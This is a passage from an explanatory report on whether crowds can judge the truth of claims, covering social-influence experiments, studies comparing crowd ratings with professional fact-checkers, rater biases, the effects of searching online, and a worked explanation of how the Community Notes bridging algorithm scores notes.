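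The study's title still makes the result sound worse than it was. The variance of the estimates fell sharply and the group's error didn't rise, so by the diversity prediction theorem the students must have become more accurate on average. The group's error even fell slightly, which Lorenz and colleagues attributed to the averages the students were shown. A few enormous guesses had pulled these averages far above most answers. For the number of murders, the true figure was 198 and the mean of the first estimates was 838. The researchers therefore measured the group's answer by the geometric mean, which gives less weight to huge guesses and was 174 for this question. Most students had guessed too low, so seeing an inflated average happened to push them towards the truth.

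Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that social influence could improve a group's estimates. They asked people to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal, and randomly assigned them to a decentralised network, a centralised network or a control group. Everyone had equal influence in the decentralised network, while one person had far more influence than the others in the centralised one. According to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, group estimates improved in decentralised networks and got worse in centralised ones.

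A group's average can improve if people with accurate first estimates change them less than others do. Suppose the truth is 100 and five people guess 90, 100, 140, 160 and 160, for an average of 130. After all five see this average, the two most accurate move a tenth of the way towards it, and the others move halfway. Their new estimates are 94, 103, 135, 145 and 145, which average 124.4. If everyone had moved by the same fraction, the average would have stayed at 130.

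In a centralised network, the result depends on who is at the centre. If all five see only one person's guess of 160 and move by the same fractions as before, the average rises to 134.6. If they see only the guess of 100, it falls to 114.2. The first voter on a public site has a similar influence, because all later voters can see that vote.

In *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015) used this difference between people to improve group estimates. In existing data, they identified the people who changed their estimates least after seeing others', and found that this subgroup's combined estimate could be much more accurate than the whole group's. The method fails if the stubborn people are confidently wrong. In *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, the accuracy of groups depended strongly on whether a question was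 "tricky", meaning that people were likely to be confident in a wrong answer. Most of the learning came from participants who admitted they were undecided. A well-written false story could be tricky in this way.

We also can't predict from the network's structure alone whether influence will help. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of centralisation depended on how people's first estimates were distributed. In an earlier model, described in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), the benefit of influence also depended on the group's initial diversity and accuracy.

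Lorenz's and Becker's experiments resemble each other more than either resembles a voting site. In both, participants gave a numerical estimate before seeing anyone else's, then revised it, and they could change it by small amounts. On a voting site, people usually see the score before they vote and have only two choices, so early mistakes can spread as they did in the example of the mayor. *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* found that influence makes crowds less accurate when people decide one after another. Becker's result therefore supports letting people revise their answers, but not showing them the score before they vote.

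### Partisan questions and politicians' statements

In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (2019), Becker and other researchers found that people's answers to factual questions became more accurate after they saw estimates from members of their own party, although this might be expected to make a shared bias worse. The two parties' answers also moved closer together, without any contact between the parties. The questions were ones on which party loyalty affects people's answers, such as the US unemployment rate. According to Inverse, 2,240 people took part in the two online experiments.

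People who know the unemployment rate may be less likely to change their answer, whichever party they support. If so, each party's average moves towards the true figure. It is less clear that this would happen when people judge whether a politician's statement is misleading, because there may be no figure that some of them know.

Espina Mairal, Bustos and colleagues tested a task closer to this in *Interactive Crowdsourcing to Fact-check Politicians*. In two experiments, 180 and 240 participants judged whether 20 politically balanced statements were true. They then saw answers from a politically uniform or mixed group and could revise their own. Only the mixed group's answers made participants more accurate than a control group.

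This result doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments on partisan estimates, which had more than five times as many participants and so could detect a smaller improvement. Participants here also judged whether statements were true instead of estimating a quantity, and they may have been more willing to defend a politician than a guess at a number.

Making individuals more accurate doesn't always make the crowd more accurate. Suppose a politician's false statement should score 0 out of 100 for truthfulness, but supporters give it 60 and opponents give it 20. If both groups see the average of 40 and move halfway towards it, their scores become 50 and 30. The average squared error of individuals falls from 2,000 to 1,700, but the crowd's average is still 40. If a platform already collects votes from both sides, letting voters see each other's answers could therefore help it less than the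 improvement in individuals suggests.

### Hiding scores and changing the order

The simplest way to prevent copying is to hide the score until a person has voted. Eickhoff's results support this, since workers were more accurate when they couldn't see earlier votes. Glenski and Weninger also report that Wu and Huberman compared two rating sites, one of which hid earlier ratings until users had voted. Opinions followed regular patterns on that site, but tended to become either neutral or extreme on the site with visible ratings. Eickhoff's comparison is better evidence because it used the same task throughout, while the two sites may have differed in other ways.

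A site could also hide the score only for the first few voters. In the example of the mayor, suppose the site reveals the votes after a fixed number of people have voted independently, and later voters know this:

| Votes hidden at the start | Chance that the crowd settles on the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| 10 | 6.3% |
| 20 | 2.2% |
| 50 | 0.1% |

Hiding early votes need not delay a popular claim's score for long, but most Reddit comments never receive any votes, so a rule that hid the first 20 votes would hide their scores permanently. Hiding votes also doesn't correct errors that people already have in common before they vote.

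Collecting independent answers before allowing discussion takes more effort, because people have to answer twice. But it lets a platform keep the unaffected first answers, as Lorenz and colleagues recommend, and still benefit from any learning in the second round. The platform could also compare the two rounds to see who changed their answers. The distinction between independent and influenced answers also matters on Community Notes, where people can rate a note after the site has begun to display it.

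Early votes can still influence later ones when a site hides vote counts but puts the most popular claims at the top. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018), in *Quantifying the impact of cognitive biases in question answering systems*, found that people favoured answers near the top of a list, especially when those answers seemed popular or when there were many to choose from. Randomising the order for each visitor spreads this advantage evenly. In an experiment by Lerman and Hogg, which Glenski and Weninger summarise, random order produced the least biased ratings, while ranking by popularity let small early differences lead to inconsistent results.

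With random order, visitors have to look through more dull material, and they can still copy each other if the scores remain visible. In the first music experiment, each visitor saw the songs in a random order, but the download counts still made success more unequal and less predictable.

A platform may be able to keep a useful ranking without letting early luck decide it. In *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues found experimentally that social influence does not inherently make outcomes unpredictable. They estimated each item's quality separately from the advantage of its position and visible popularity, then gave the best items the most prominent places.

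A simpler version would show a small share of visitors a random list without scores, and use only their votes to rank claims, highest-rated first, for everyone else. If a site has 100 new claims and 10,000 visitors who each read five, setting aside a tenth of the visitors would give each claim about 50 independent readers.

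## Which biases appear when crowds check facts?

A platform that ranks claims by its readers' ratings needs those readers to judge claims reasonably well. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, tested readers' judgement on 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged for possible fact-checking. They paid 1,128 Americans to rate the accuracy of 20 articles each. The raters saw only the headline and opening sentence, and took about 36 seconds per article. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article online.

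The fact-checkers' scores correlated with each other at 0.62 on average, and all three put an article in the same category only 49 per cent of the time. Small crowds with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans agreed with the fact-checkers nearly as well as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. When raters could see the publisher's name, the average score from eight of them correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, and the average from 22 correlated at 0.66. The crowd agreed with the fact-checkers about as well on political articles as on others, although the fact-checkers agreed with each other less on politics.

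A crowd of 26 scored a true article above one that was not true 86 per cent of the time. This rose to at least 90 per cent when the fact-checkers were unanimous and fell to between 74 and 78 per cent when they disagreed. Individual raters often misjudged the headlines, even when the crowd did well.

### Why a second study was less favourable

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) reached a gloomier conclusion in *Moderating with the Mob*. In their study, one fact-checker agreed with the most common answer of the others 72.8 per cent of the time. About 90 ordinary Americans judged each of the same 135 articles. The most common answer in a crowd drawn from them matched the fact-checkers' less than 63 per cent of the time, or 64 per cent if the crowd contained only people who knew a lot about politics. The best machine-learning methods for combining the crowd's answers reached 68 per cent,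 compared with 69.4 per cent for a fact-checker on the same articles.

The two studies gave their crowds different tasks and measured success differently:

| | Allen and colleagues | Godel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | Flagged by Facebook, from mainstream and low-quality outlets | Popular articles from low-quality outlets only |
| Age of articles | Often months or years | Less than three days |
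| What raters saw | Headline and opening sentence | Whole article |
| Measure | Correlation with the average of three fact-checkers | Share of articles matching the fact-checkers' most common answer |
| Crowd | 0.66 (22 raters) | Below 63% |
| One fact-checker | 0.62 | 72.8% |

The choice of articles may explain much of the gap. Sanderson and Tucker mention unpublished results in which people judged articles from mainstream outlets significantly better than articles from low-quality ones. Timing could matter too, because raters who judge a story within three days often have no published fact-check to rely on.

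Allen's comparison also made the crowd look better than it was, because it compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, but each fact-checker with only one other. An average is easier to predict than one person's score because some of the individual errors cancel. If three equally variable fact-checkers correlate at 0.62, a crowd that correlates at 0.66 with their average should correlate at only about 0.57 with any one of them (0.66 × √(3 + 6 × 0.62) ÷ 3). Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, found in the study's own appendix that the crowd did slightly worse than a fact-checker on a like-for-like comparison.

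The unfavourable result is also uncertain. CSMaP, the New York University centre behind the study, announced in *Can Ordinary Users Effectively Fact-Check Fake News in Real Time* that ordinary users cannot effectively identify false news in real time, compared with professionals. But with 135 articles, an accuracy of 65 per cent has a 95 per cent margin of error of about eight percentage points. Resnick and colleagues point out that the gap between a crowd of 25 (62 per cent) and a fact-checker (69 per cent) could easily be due to chance.

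Resnick and colleagues then had new raters judge 368 articles taken from both studies. They scored crowds and journalists by how well they predicted the rating of one other journalist. When raters simply opened the article and said how misleading it was, eight of them did as well as one journalist, but 54 did not do as well as two journalists. On articles from fringe outlets, raters agreed with journalists less, but journalists also agreed less with each other. The choice of articles is therefore probably not the whole explanation. Since these raters worked weeks or months after publication, crowds may still be worse at judging fresh stories.

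Later work mostly supports the favourable view of crowds. beSpacific's *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* quotes the abstract of a research review, which reports that crowd and fact-checker ratings correlate strongly across different designs, articles and groups of people. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023), a doctoral thesis based on thousands of judgements, found that crowd workers often agree with experts and improve with experience. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026), a paper on Community Notes, is more cautious, citing a 2022 comparison in which crowds matched experts in some settings, but relied on inconsistent sources and failed to produce usable results in others.

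### Raters who answer "true" too often

A crowd's scores can correlate strongly with fact-checkers' and still be biased, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. Draws, La Barbera and colleagues studied the errors themselves in *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks* (2022). They first looked for patterns in data from the earlier study, in which crowd workers rated politicians' statements on seven qualities as well as overall truthfulness. They formed seven hypotheses from these patterns, preregistered them, and tested them on new workers who judged the same 180 statements.

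Experts at PolitiFact had rated 120 of these statements, mostly by American politicians, and experts at the Australian broadcaster ABC had rated the other 60. The selection was balanced by party and level of truthfulness. The researchers set up 200 tasks of 11 statements each, for a total of 2,200 judgements. Two statements in each task served only to catch careless workers, which left about 1,800 judgements of the 180 expert-rated statements, ten for each. The total of 2,200 is inconsistent with the paper's report that 302 people completed the task, which would produce 3,322 judgements. Another 2,065 people gave up, nearly all of them by the time they reached the first statement, so those who finished may have been unusually patient.

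PolitiFact uses six categories, ABC three and the crowd workers five, so Draws and colleagues converted all of them to three levels:

| Level | PolitiFact | ABC | Worker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Pants on fire, false | Negative | −2 or −1 |
| 0 | Barely true, half true | In between | 0 |
| +1 | Mostly true, true | Positive | +1 or +2 |

A worker's error is their level minus the expert's. Someone who answers +1 for a half-true statement has an error of +1, and someone who answers −1 for a true statement has an error of −2. The conversion loses some detail, because a worker who only leans towards "true" on a half-true statement is counted as a full level wrong, just like one who is sure it is true.

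On average, workers overestimated truthfulness by 0.33 of a level. Each worker judged nine real statements, of which experts had rated three false, three in between and three true. The experts' ratings therefore averaged zero, so a worker's average error is the same as their average answer. An average of 0.33 means three more "true" than "false" answers out of nine, for instance five "true", two "in between" and two "false".

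This is the clearest measurement of a shared bias in a crowd judging social claims. The standard deviation between workers was 0.46, so with about 300 workers the 95 per cent margin of error is about 0.05 either way. The earlier data gave almost the same estimate of the bias, 0.32. Both groups judged the same statements, so this agreement shows that the result holds for other raters but doesn't show whether it holds for other claims.

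The cause is less clear. Some people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire, which would raise the average even if they gave no thought to politics. Workers may also have assumed that most published statements are true. That assumption could be reasonable in everyday life, but it leads to errors in a sample where only a third of the statements are true. It might cause a smaller error on a platform where most claims are accurate.

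If the overestimate is the same for every claim, it doesn't affect how the claims rank, and a platform can correct it by subtracting 0.33 from each average. It matters more when the platform uses a fixed cutoff to label claims. Allen and colleagues found that the best cutoff for calling an article true was slightly above the middle of the scale, as we would expect if their raters were also a little generous.

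The overestimate probably isn't the same for every claim, though. American workers overestimated statements from the Australian Labor party by 0.51 on average and those from the Australian Liberal party by only 0.08. Most of them probably had no strong feelings about either party, so something in the statements themselves may have made one set more believable. Subtracting the same number from every score wouldn't remove this difference.

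### Liking the speaker

Workers also said how much they liked the person who made each statement, or that they didn't know them. The more they liked the speaker, the more they overestimated the statement's truthfulness (correlation 0.25). Those who disliked the speaker tended to underestimate it. Draws and colleagues see this as a sign of the affect heuristic, the tendency to judge a claim by how much one likes or dislikes its speaker or subject.

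The result also looks like a halo effect, because a general feeling about a person goes together with a judgement of something else. But the researchers measured liking without varying it, so they can't tell whether it came before the judgement. A worker who finds a statement convincing may like the politician more for having made it. Liking was also positively related to all the other qualities that workers rated. This would happen if feelings influenced every answer, but also if some workers tend to choose high numbers. If that tendency accounted for a quarter of the variation in both liking and error, it would produce a correlation of 0.25 without any halo effect.

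The lack of a clear party effect adds to the doubt. If loyalty to a politician made people more generous, Republicans should have been more generous to Republican statements and Democrats to Democratic ones. The earlier data showed signs of this, but the new study found no significant interaction between the worker's party and the statement's (p = 0.112). This doesn't show that party makes no difference, because the researchers used party membership as a stand-in for supporting a statement's message, and a third of the statements came from Australian parties that no American worker could belong to.

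A convincing test would randomly attach different speakers' names to the same statement, as the experiments on sources did with articles. Raters might still differ partly because they were responding reasonably to each speaker's record. Researchers could separate this from bias by choosing speakers with similar records who differ in popularity.

Even if the effect is real, it would be modest for one rater, because a correlation of 0.25 means that liking accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in errors. In a crowd, the errors of admirers and critics partly cancel out, so a widely loved charity founder would benefit more than a politician who divides opinion.

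Workers who were more confident tended to make larger errors (a correlation of 0.20), so giving more weight to confident raters could make a crowd's judgements less accurate. A preference for high numbers could again partly explain this, because workers who use the top of every scale will report high confidence and call too many statements true.

Workers with a stronger belief in science also made larger errors, the opposite of what Draws and colleagues had predicted. This link appeared only when the analysis controlled for the workers' other traits, so it is weak evidence for excluding anyone. The relation between trust in politics and error did not meet the study's strict threshold for significance, and scores on a test of careful reasoning had no clear relation to error.

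### When one bias offsets another

In the earlier data, the average worker judged other parties' statements more accurately than their own party's. Draws and colleagues attribute this to a general tendency to overestimate truthfulness, which distrust of other parties reduced and loyalty to one's own party increased.

Take a half-true statement with a correct score of 0. Everyone is 0.33 too generous, and liking or disliking the speaker moves a rater by another 0.25, an invented figure:

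| | Score | Squared error | Score after subtracting 0.33 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admirers | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Critics | 0.08 | 0.01 | −0.25 | 0.06 |
| Equal mix | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |

The critics are the most accurate group at first, but only because their dislike of the politician nearly cancels the general overestimate. Subtracting that overestimate makes the mixed crowd correct but the critics less accurate. If a platform had instead given the critics more weight because of their initial accuracy, its results would have depended on their dislike of this politician. The same people would be less accurate about a speaker they admired.

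Hiding the speaker's name would move both groups to 0.33 and leave the mixed crowd's average unchanged. Removing a bias from individuals therefore helps a crowd only if the bias wasn't already cancelling out. Draws and colleagues still recommend hiding unnecessary details such as the speaker's name where possible, which makes sense if the platform doesn't know whether admirers and critics are evenly balanced.

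Allen and colleagues showed the publisher's name to only half their raters. Seeing it raised the crowd's correlation with the fact-checkers by 0.03 to 0.06. Publishers' reputations may help raters spot false stories, but the fact-checkers probably knew the publisher too. If both groups marked down the same distrusted outlets, they would agree more whether or not the individual articles were accurate.

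### Claims that people have met before

The illusory truth effect is people's tendency to judge a claim as more true because they have encountered it before or because it is easy to process. In a 1977 experiment, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate the truth of 60 plausible statements on a seven-point scale in each of three sessions, held two weeks apart. Twenty statements appeared in every session, and the rest were new each time. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7. Ratings of the new statements did not rise, so the students had not just become more trusting in general.

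Repetition could easily bias a whole crowd in the same direction. If seeing a rumour about a minister twice adds half a point to a person's rating, the crowd's average will be half a point too high when every rater has already seen it twice, and 0.05 too high when only a tenth have. Two equally false claims could then get different scores just because one had spread further. Hiding votes or shuffling the order of the evidence would not help, because the raters saw the claim before they started rating.

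Platforms are particularly exposed to this effect of repetition because the claims they most want to check are often ones that many people have already seen. Facebook, for example, favoured widely shared articles when it selected material for Allen and colleagues. Repetition should raise the scores of true claims too, so a crowd might not lose much accuracy when widely shared claims are mostly true. It would do worst on a false story that had spread widely before the crowd rated it.

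Hasher and colleagues tested general knowledge, so the size of the effect on crowd judgements of political claims is an inference. Draws and colleagues didn't ask workers whether they had seen the politicians' statements before, so familiarity could explain some of the 0.33 overestimate. A platform could measure the effect by showing a claim to a random half of its raters a week before asking everyone to judge it. Allen and colleagues see the effect as a reason to move doubtful articles down the page as well as label them, because readers who never see a claim can't find it familiar.

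### Possible biases and measured ones

In *Cognitive Biases in Fact-Checking and Their Countermeasures*, Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2024) identified 39 biases that could affect fact-checkers. They started with 221 biases combined from existing lists, including Wikipedia's. Two of the researchers independently chose which to keep, then settled their disagreements, and a third checked the result. They kept any bias for which they could describe a plausible situation, even if it was unlikely to occur.

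Soprano and colleagues ran no experiments, so their list of 39 biases is not a count of biases found in crowds. For 16 of the 39, they found no fact-checking research to support the situation they described. The list includes the affect heuristic and overconfidence, and Draws's study gives at least some evidence for both. It also includes the "Google effect", in which people forget information they can easily look up. The list does not show which of these biases should concern a platform most.

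The biases also overlap, and researchers use their names differently. The review treats the halo effect as another name for authority bias, or too much trust in an authority's opinion. That definition would cover trust in a famous physicist's claim about a mayor, but not the case of the Belgian instructor whose accent people found irritating when he acted coldly. The halo effect reported in one paper may therefore differ from the one reported in another.

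Soprano and colleagues propose 11 countermeasures. Before the task, a platform can train raters, give them clear instructions and keep them engaged. During the task, it can provide a controlled search engine, tell raters about any automated help, let them discuss claims, require evidence and ask them to revise their answers. It can also assign claims at random, use several raters with varied backgrounds and allow enough time.

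Most of the support for these measures comes from tasks other than fact-checking, and some of the measures may have side effects. Requiring evidence has reduced anchoring in other tasks, but it may also make people defend their original opinion. Giving raters more time can reduce the urge to follow the majority, although overthinking can strengthen anchoring. Using several raters from varied backgrounds has the best support in fact-checking itself, from the studies of balanced crowds, but it can't remove an error that people of all backgrounds share.

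*A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, by Draws, Rieger and colleagues, provides a shorter list of 12 questions for use before data collection, adapted from a 2011 checklist for business decisions. One is whether raters could be swayed by how much they like the items, and another is whether they can see other people's evaluations. The question about anchoring also covers primacy and recency effects. Other questions concern working conditions, such as whether workers might fear not being paid.

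The researchers tried the checklist on a task in which workers judged how strongly web pages supported or opposed something, such as keeping zoos. They used it to identify three possible biases, then tested for them in 1,994 judgements from 109 workers. Workers' own opinions correlated with their average answer at 0.27, which they took as a sign of confirmation bias (seeing what one already believes). Each worker's first answer correlated with the average of the rest at 0.31, which they took as a sign of anchoring. They found no halo effect.

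These tests were rather indirect. Someone who tends to choose high numbers will do so on both the first page and the later ones, so a correlation between the answers doesn't show that the first influenced the others. The test for a halo effect compared the range of answers from workers who said they knew more about the topic with the range from those who said they knew less. It wouldn't detect whether an attractive or well-known source changed how workers saw a page.

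The researchers then removed ambiguous pages, recruited workers with better records and repeated the task with more topics. Both correlations fell almost to zero, and agreement between workers rose from 0.21 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect. However, the researchers made several changes at once, and the second group had only 56 workers. The 95 per cent ranges still allow correlations of about 0.2 for confirmation bias and 0.3 for anchoring. A platform also can't discard ambiguous claims so easily, because those are often the ones people most need help with.

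Draws, Rieger and colleagues also applied the checklist to 27 published crowdsourcing studies. They judged that a halo effect could have occurred in 78 per cent of them and an effect of other people's opinions in 15 per cent. These percentages describe the design of the tasks, because a study counted if the experts had good reason to think a bias may have occurred, whether or not it changed any answers. Early votes distorted results in several of the experiments on voting sites, so the figure for other people's opinions is low mainly because researchers seldom let workers see them.

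### Looking for evidence before rating

Asking raters to look for evidence is the countermeasure that researchers have tested most directly on news. In addition to the raters who only read the article, Resnick and colleagues had a second group search online and submit the best link they found. A third group read up to four links that the second group had submitted, chosen to include those most popular with liberals, moderates and conservatives. Each article received 54 ratings in each condition:

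| | Article only | Own search | Links from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Correlation between liberals' and conservatives' averages | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Raters needed to match one journalist | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Raters needed to match two journalists | More than 54 | 8 | 14 |
| Raters needed to match three journalists | More than 54 | 16 | More than 54 |

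Evidence improved the ratings more than extra raters did. Raters in the study earned 50 cents for a rating without research and a dollar for one with it. Eight raters who did their own research cost $8 in total and did as well as two journalists, while 54 who read only the article cost $27 and did not do as well.

Raters who read the same links agreed with each other most, but large groups of them predicted the journalists' ratings less well than large groups who had searched separately. Resnick and colleagues suggest that the shared links led to correlated errors. If one of the four links for an article is misleading, all 54 raters may read it, whereas fewer would find it by searching separately. A platform that chose the method with the most agreement between raters would therefore have chosen a less accurate one for large groups.

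Some of the benefit of searching may come from who took part. Only 28 per cent of those assigned to search passed the qualification stage, compared with 41 per cent of those who read only the article, so the searchers may have been more careful people. The journalists also had to search and may have found the same pages as the raters, which could raise agreement between the two groups even if those pages were wrong. On Godel's articles, agreement between liberals and conservatives was 0.83 with or without searching.

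In the first experiment of *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) encouraged a random half of about 3,000 Americans to search online before judging recent articles. Searching made people 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. This is a relative rise of 19 per cent, which implies an increase from about 30 to 36 per cent.

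In three further experiments, people judged an article, searched and then judged it again. Belief in false articles rose by about seven points each time, including for articles several months old and articles about COVID-19. In the first of these three, 17.6 per cent of those who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while 5.8 per cent of those who had wrongly called it true changed to false. Some people might have changed their answers on a second look even without searching, so the earlier randomised experiment is better evidence that searching caused the rise.

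A fifth experiment recorded the search results people saw, and those who saw low-quality results were more likely to believe the false articles. Aslett and colleagues explain that unreliable outlets often copy each other's stories and use distinctive phrases, so someone who searches for such a phrase finds several sites that seem to confirm the claim. These sites may all repeat one mistake, so a crowd of people searching independently may still be relying on the same evidence.

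The change could be small for each person and still reverse a crowd's answer. If each of 101 independent raters has a 47 per cent chance of calling a false article true, the majority will be wrong about 27 per cent of the time. If searching raises each rater's chance to 53 per cent, that figure becomes about 73 per cent. The same six-point increase would hardly affect the majority's answer if few people believed the article to begin with.

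Some studies find that searching increases false belief, but in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 participants rated misleading videos as less credible on average after searching online (1.9) than before (2.2). This may be because reliable information about the videos' claims was easier to find than information about obscure news stories, although Aslett and colleagues found that searching increased false belief even for popular articles about COVID-19.

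Aslett's results are also compatible with those of Resnick and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. In Aslett's study, searching increased belief in both false articles and true articles from low-quality sources. If it raised the scores of both by the same amount, the correlation with journalists would hardly change, even though more people would believe false stories. This can't be the whole explanation, since searching improved the correlation in Resnick's study and increased the number of articles that nearly everyone called false. The requirement to submit a link, the more careful raters and the wider mix of articles may all have helped.

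Resnick and colleagues suspect that the best method would combine people's own searches with links found by others, especially by people with different politics. Aslett's experiments suggest that a platform should also check which sites its raters find. If platforms begin using crowd ratings to decide what to label, people who spread false stories will have a reason to plant supporting pages for raters to find.

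## Does Community Notes cancel the biases of its raters?

Researchers choose the claims that paid crowds rate, and usually average the answers. On Community Notes, volunteers choose what to rate, often because they feel strongly about it, and X combines their ratings by bridging instead of averaging. Bridging rewards agreement among raters who usually disagree. It removes much of the bias that divides raters into camps, but has little effect on a bias that the camps share.

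### How a note reaches the public

X accepts contributors who have used the site for at least six months, verified a phone number and followed its rules, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026). They start by rating other people's notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that they can write their own only after enough of their ratings have matched the final results.

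A note is a short text, usually with a link to a source. Raters rate it Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, and can tick reasons for their answer. At first only contributors see the note. If the algorithm finds enough agreement, X displays it under the post for everyone. The score changes as new ratings arrive, so a displayed note can disappear. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, report that only about 10 per cent of notes ever appear publicly under a post.

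### The bridging equation

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original algorithm, which they developed at Twitter before the company became X. It predicts each rating, where 1 means Helpful and 0 means Not Helpful, from four parts:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, iᵤ is the leniency of rater u, and iₙ is the helpfulness of note n, which X uses to decide whether to display the note. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, fᵤ, by the note's viewpoint, fₙ, so the predicted rating goes up if they have the same sign and down if they have opposite signs.

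Contributors don't tell the algorithm their politics. It works out viewpoints from who agrees with whom, so the line it finds may run from left to right or may reflect some other division that explains the ratings better. To find all these values at once, it minimises the following sum over all the ratings:

(rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15(μ² + iᵤ² + iₙ²) + 0.03(fᵤ² + fₙ²)

The first term is the prediction error. The other two are penalties, known as regularisation, which keep the values close to zero unless the ratings justify moving them. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so the algorithm explains the ratings by viewpoint as far as it can before attributing them to a note's helpfulness.

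In the original version, a note counted as helpful if it scored at least 0.40 and as not helpful if it scored −0.08 or less. Notes in between needed more ratings. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, add that the note's viewpoint must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The algorithm runs twice, and after the first run it drops people who had written too many poor notes and raters for whom less than 66 per cent of early ratings matched the provisional results. In the pilot, this removed about half the raters.

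The equation was still at the centre of the code in June 2025, but X had added many rules around it. "Somewhat Helpful" now counts as 0.5. X's *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), part of the code's public documentation, describes separate models for established countries, newer ones and particular topics. It also describes a higher threshold for a note if more raters tick "Incorrect" than their past ratings would suggest. Another rule makes a note Not Helpful if raters on both sides clearly mark it down. X also holds back every note for at least 30 minutes, and for up to three hours if a separate model predicts that the note will soon lose its Helpful status.

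### Three notes worked by hand

Suppose a post claims that a mayor steered a contract to a friend, and contributors propose three notes. Ten supporters of the mayor, with a viewpoint of +1, and ten opponents, with a viewpoint of −1, rate each note. All the raters are equally lenient (iᵤ = 0), and μ is 0.17, the value that Truong and colleagues obtained from the full data.

The first note calls the accuser a paid liar. All ten supporters rate it helpful and no opponents do. The second links to the official record, which shows that the contract went to the lowest bidder, and nine people in each camp rate it helpful. The third is elegantly written and cites a respected newspaper, but the article is about a different contract. Hardly anyone opens the link, and nine people in each camp again rate the note helpful. If everyone had read the article, only three in each camp would have rated the note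 helpful.

Scoring a note starts with subtracting μ from its ratings. For the first note, this leaves 0.83 for each supporter and −0.17 for each opponent, so the average is 0.33 and half the gap between the camps is 0.5. With equal camps, the sum is smallest when the note's helpfulness is the average divided by 1.15 and its viewpoint is half the gap divided by 1.03.

| Note | Supporters who rate it helpful | Opponents who rate it helpful | Helpfulness, iₙ | Viewpoint, fₙ | Displayed? |
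|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.29 | 0.49 | No |
| Sound | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.63 | 0 | Yes |
| Polished but wrong | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.63 | 0 | Yes |
| Polished but wrong, if everyone had read the source | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.11 | 0 | No |

The algorithm attributes the supporters' enthusiasm for the partisan note mostly to their viewpoint, and would do so even if the mayor's supporters outnumbered the opponents. If 180 of 200 raters were supporters, 90 per cent of the partisan note's ratings would be "helpful", but it would score only 0.26. The sound note, with 90 per cent approval in each camp, would score 0.52 from the same raters.

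The third note gets the same scores as the second because the algorithm receives the same ratings. If every rater overrates a note by b, its helpfulness rises by b/1.15 and its viewpoint doesn't change. The elegant prose and the famous newspaper raised the average rating by 0.6, which raised helpfulness by 0.52. The halo doesn't have to be equally strong in both camps for the note to appear. If the third note won over nine supporters but only five opponents, it would still score 0.46.

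The filter on raters could make this worse, because it would count anyone who opened the link and rated the third note Not Helpful as wrong. X's rule about "Incorrect" ratings has the opposite effect, but only if enough raters notice the mistake.

We can infer from the equation that bridging fails on the third note, but neither Wojcik and colleagues nor the later evaluations of the algorithm tested this directly. A direct test would keep a note's content the same, vary its prose or the prestige of its source, and compare the scores. Wojcik and colleagues do warn that large groups might rate a misleading note helpful because it fits what they already believe.

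The indirect evidence is mixed. In R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study of notes written by AI, raters who found a note helpful ticked "clearly written" 67 per cent of the time and "cites good sources" 59 per cent of the time. Style and sources evidently matter to raters, but clear writing does make a note more helpful, and the ticks don't show whether raters opened the links. However, Truong and colleagues cite earlier studies that found displayed notes generally accurate, so notes like the third one are probably not typical.

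### What the early tests showed

Wojcik and colleagues compared bridging with an older rule, which selected a note if at least 84 per cent of its ratings were helpful. In December 2021, they surveyed 7,387 Twitter users, showing some a potentially misleading tweet alone and others the tweet with a note. Notes chosen by the old rule made people 22 per cent less likely to agree with the tweet, compared with 41 per cent for notes chosen by bridging. Democrats found the bridging notes about three percentage points more helpful than those from the simpler methods, and Republicans found them about ten points more helpful. We would expect a larger gain among Republicans if the old rule had favoured notes that appealed to one side.

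The researchers also used this survey to choose between several algorithms, so the chosen algorithm's result may have been partly due to chance. When they tested it on 15,935 users the following April, it reduced agreement with the tweets by 26 per cent. That is not much better than the old rule's 22 per cent, although the second survey used different notes, including some that scored too low to be displayed. The notes worked about equally well on Democrats and Republicans.

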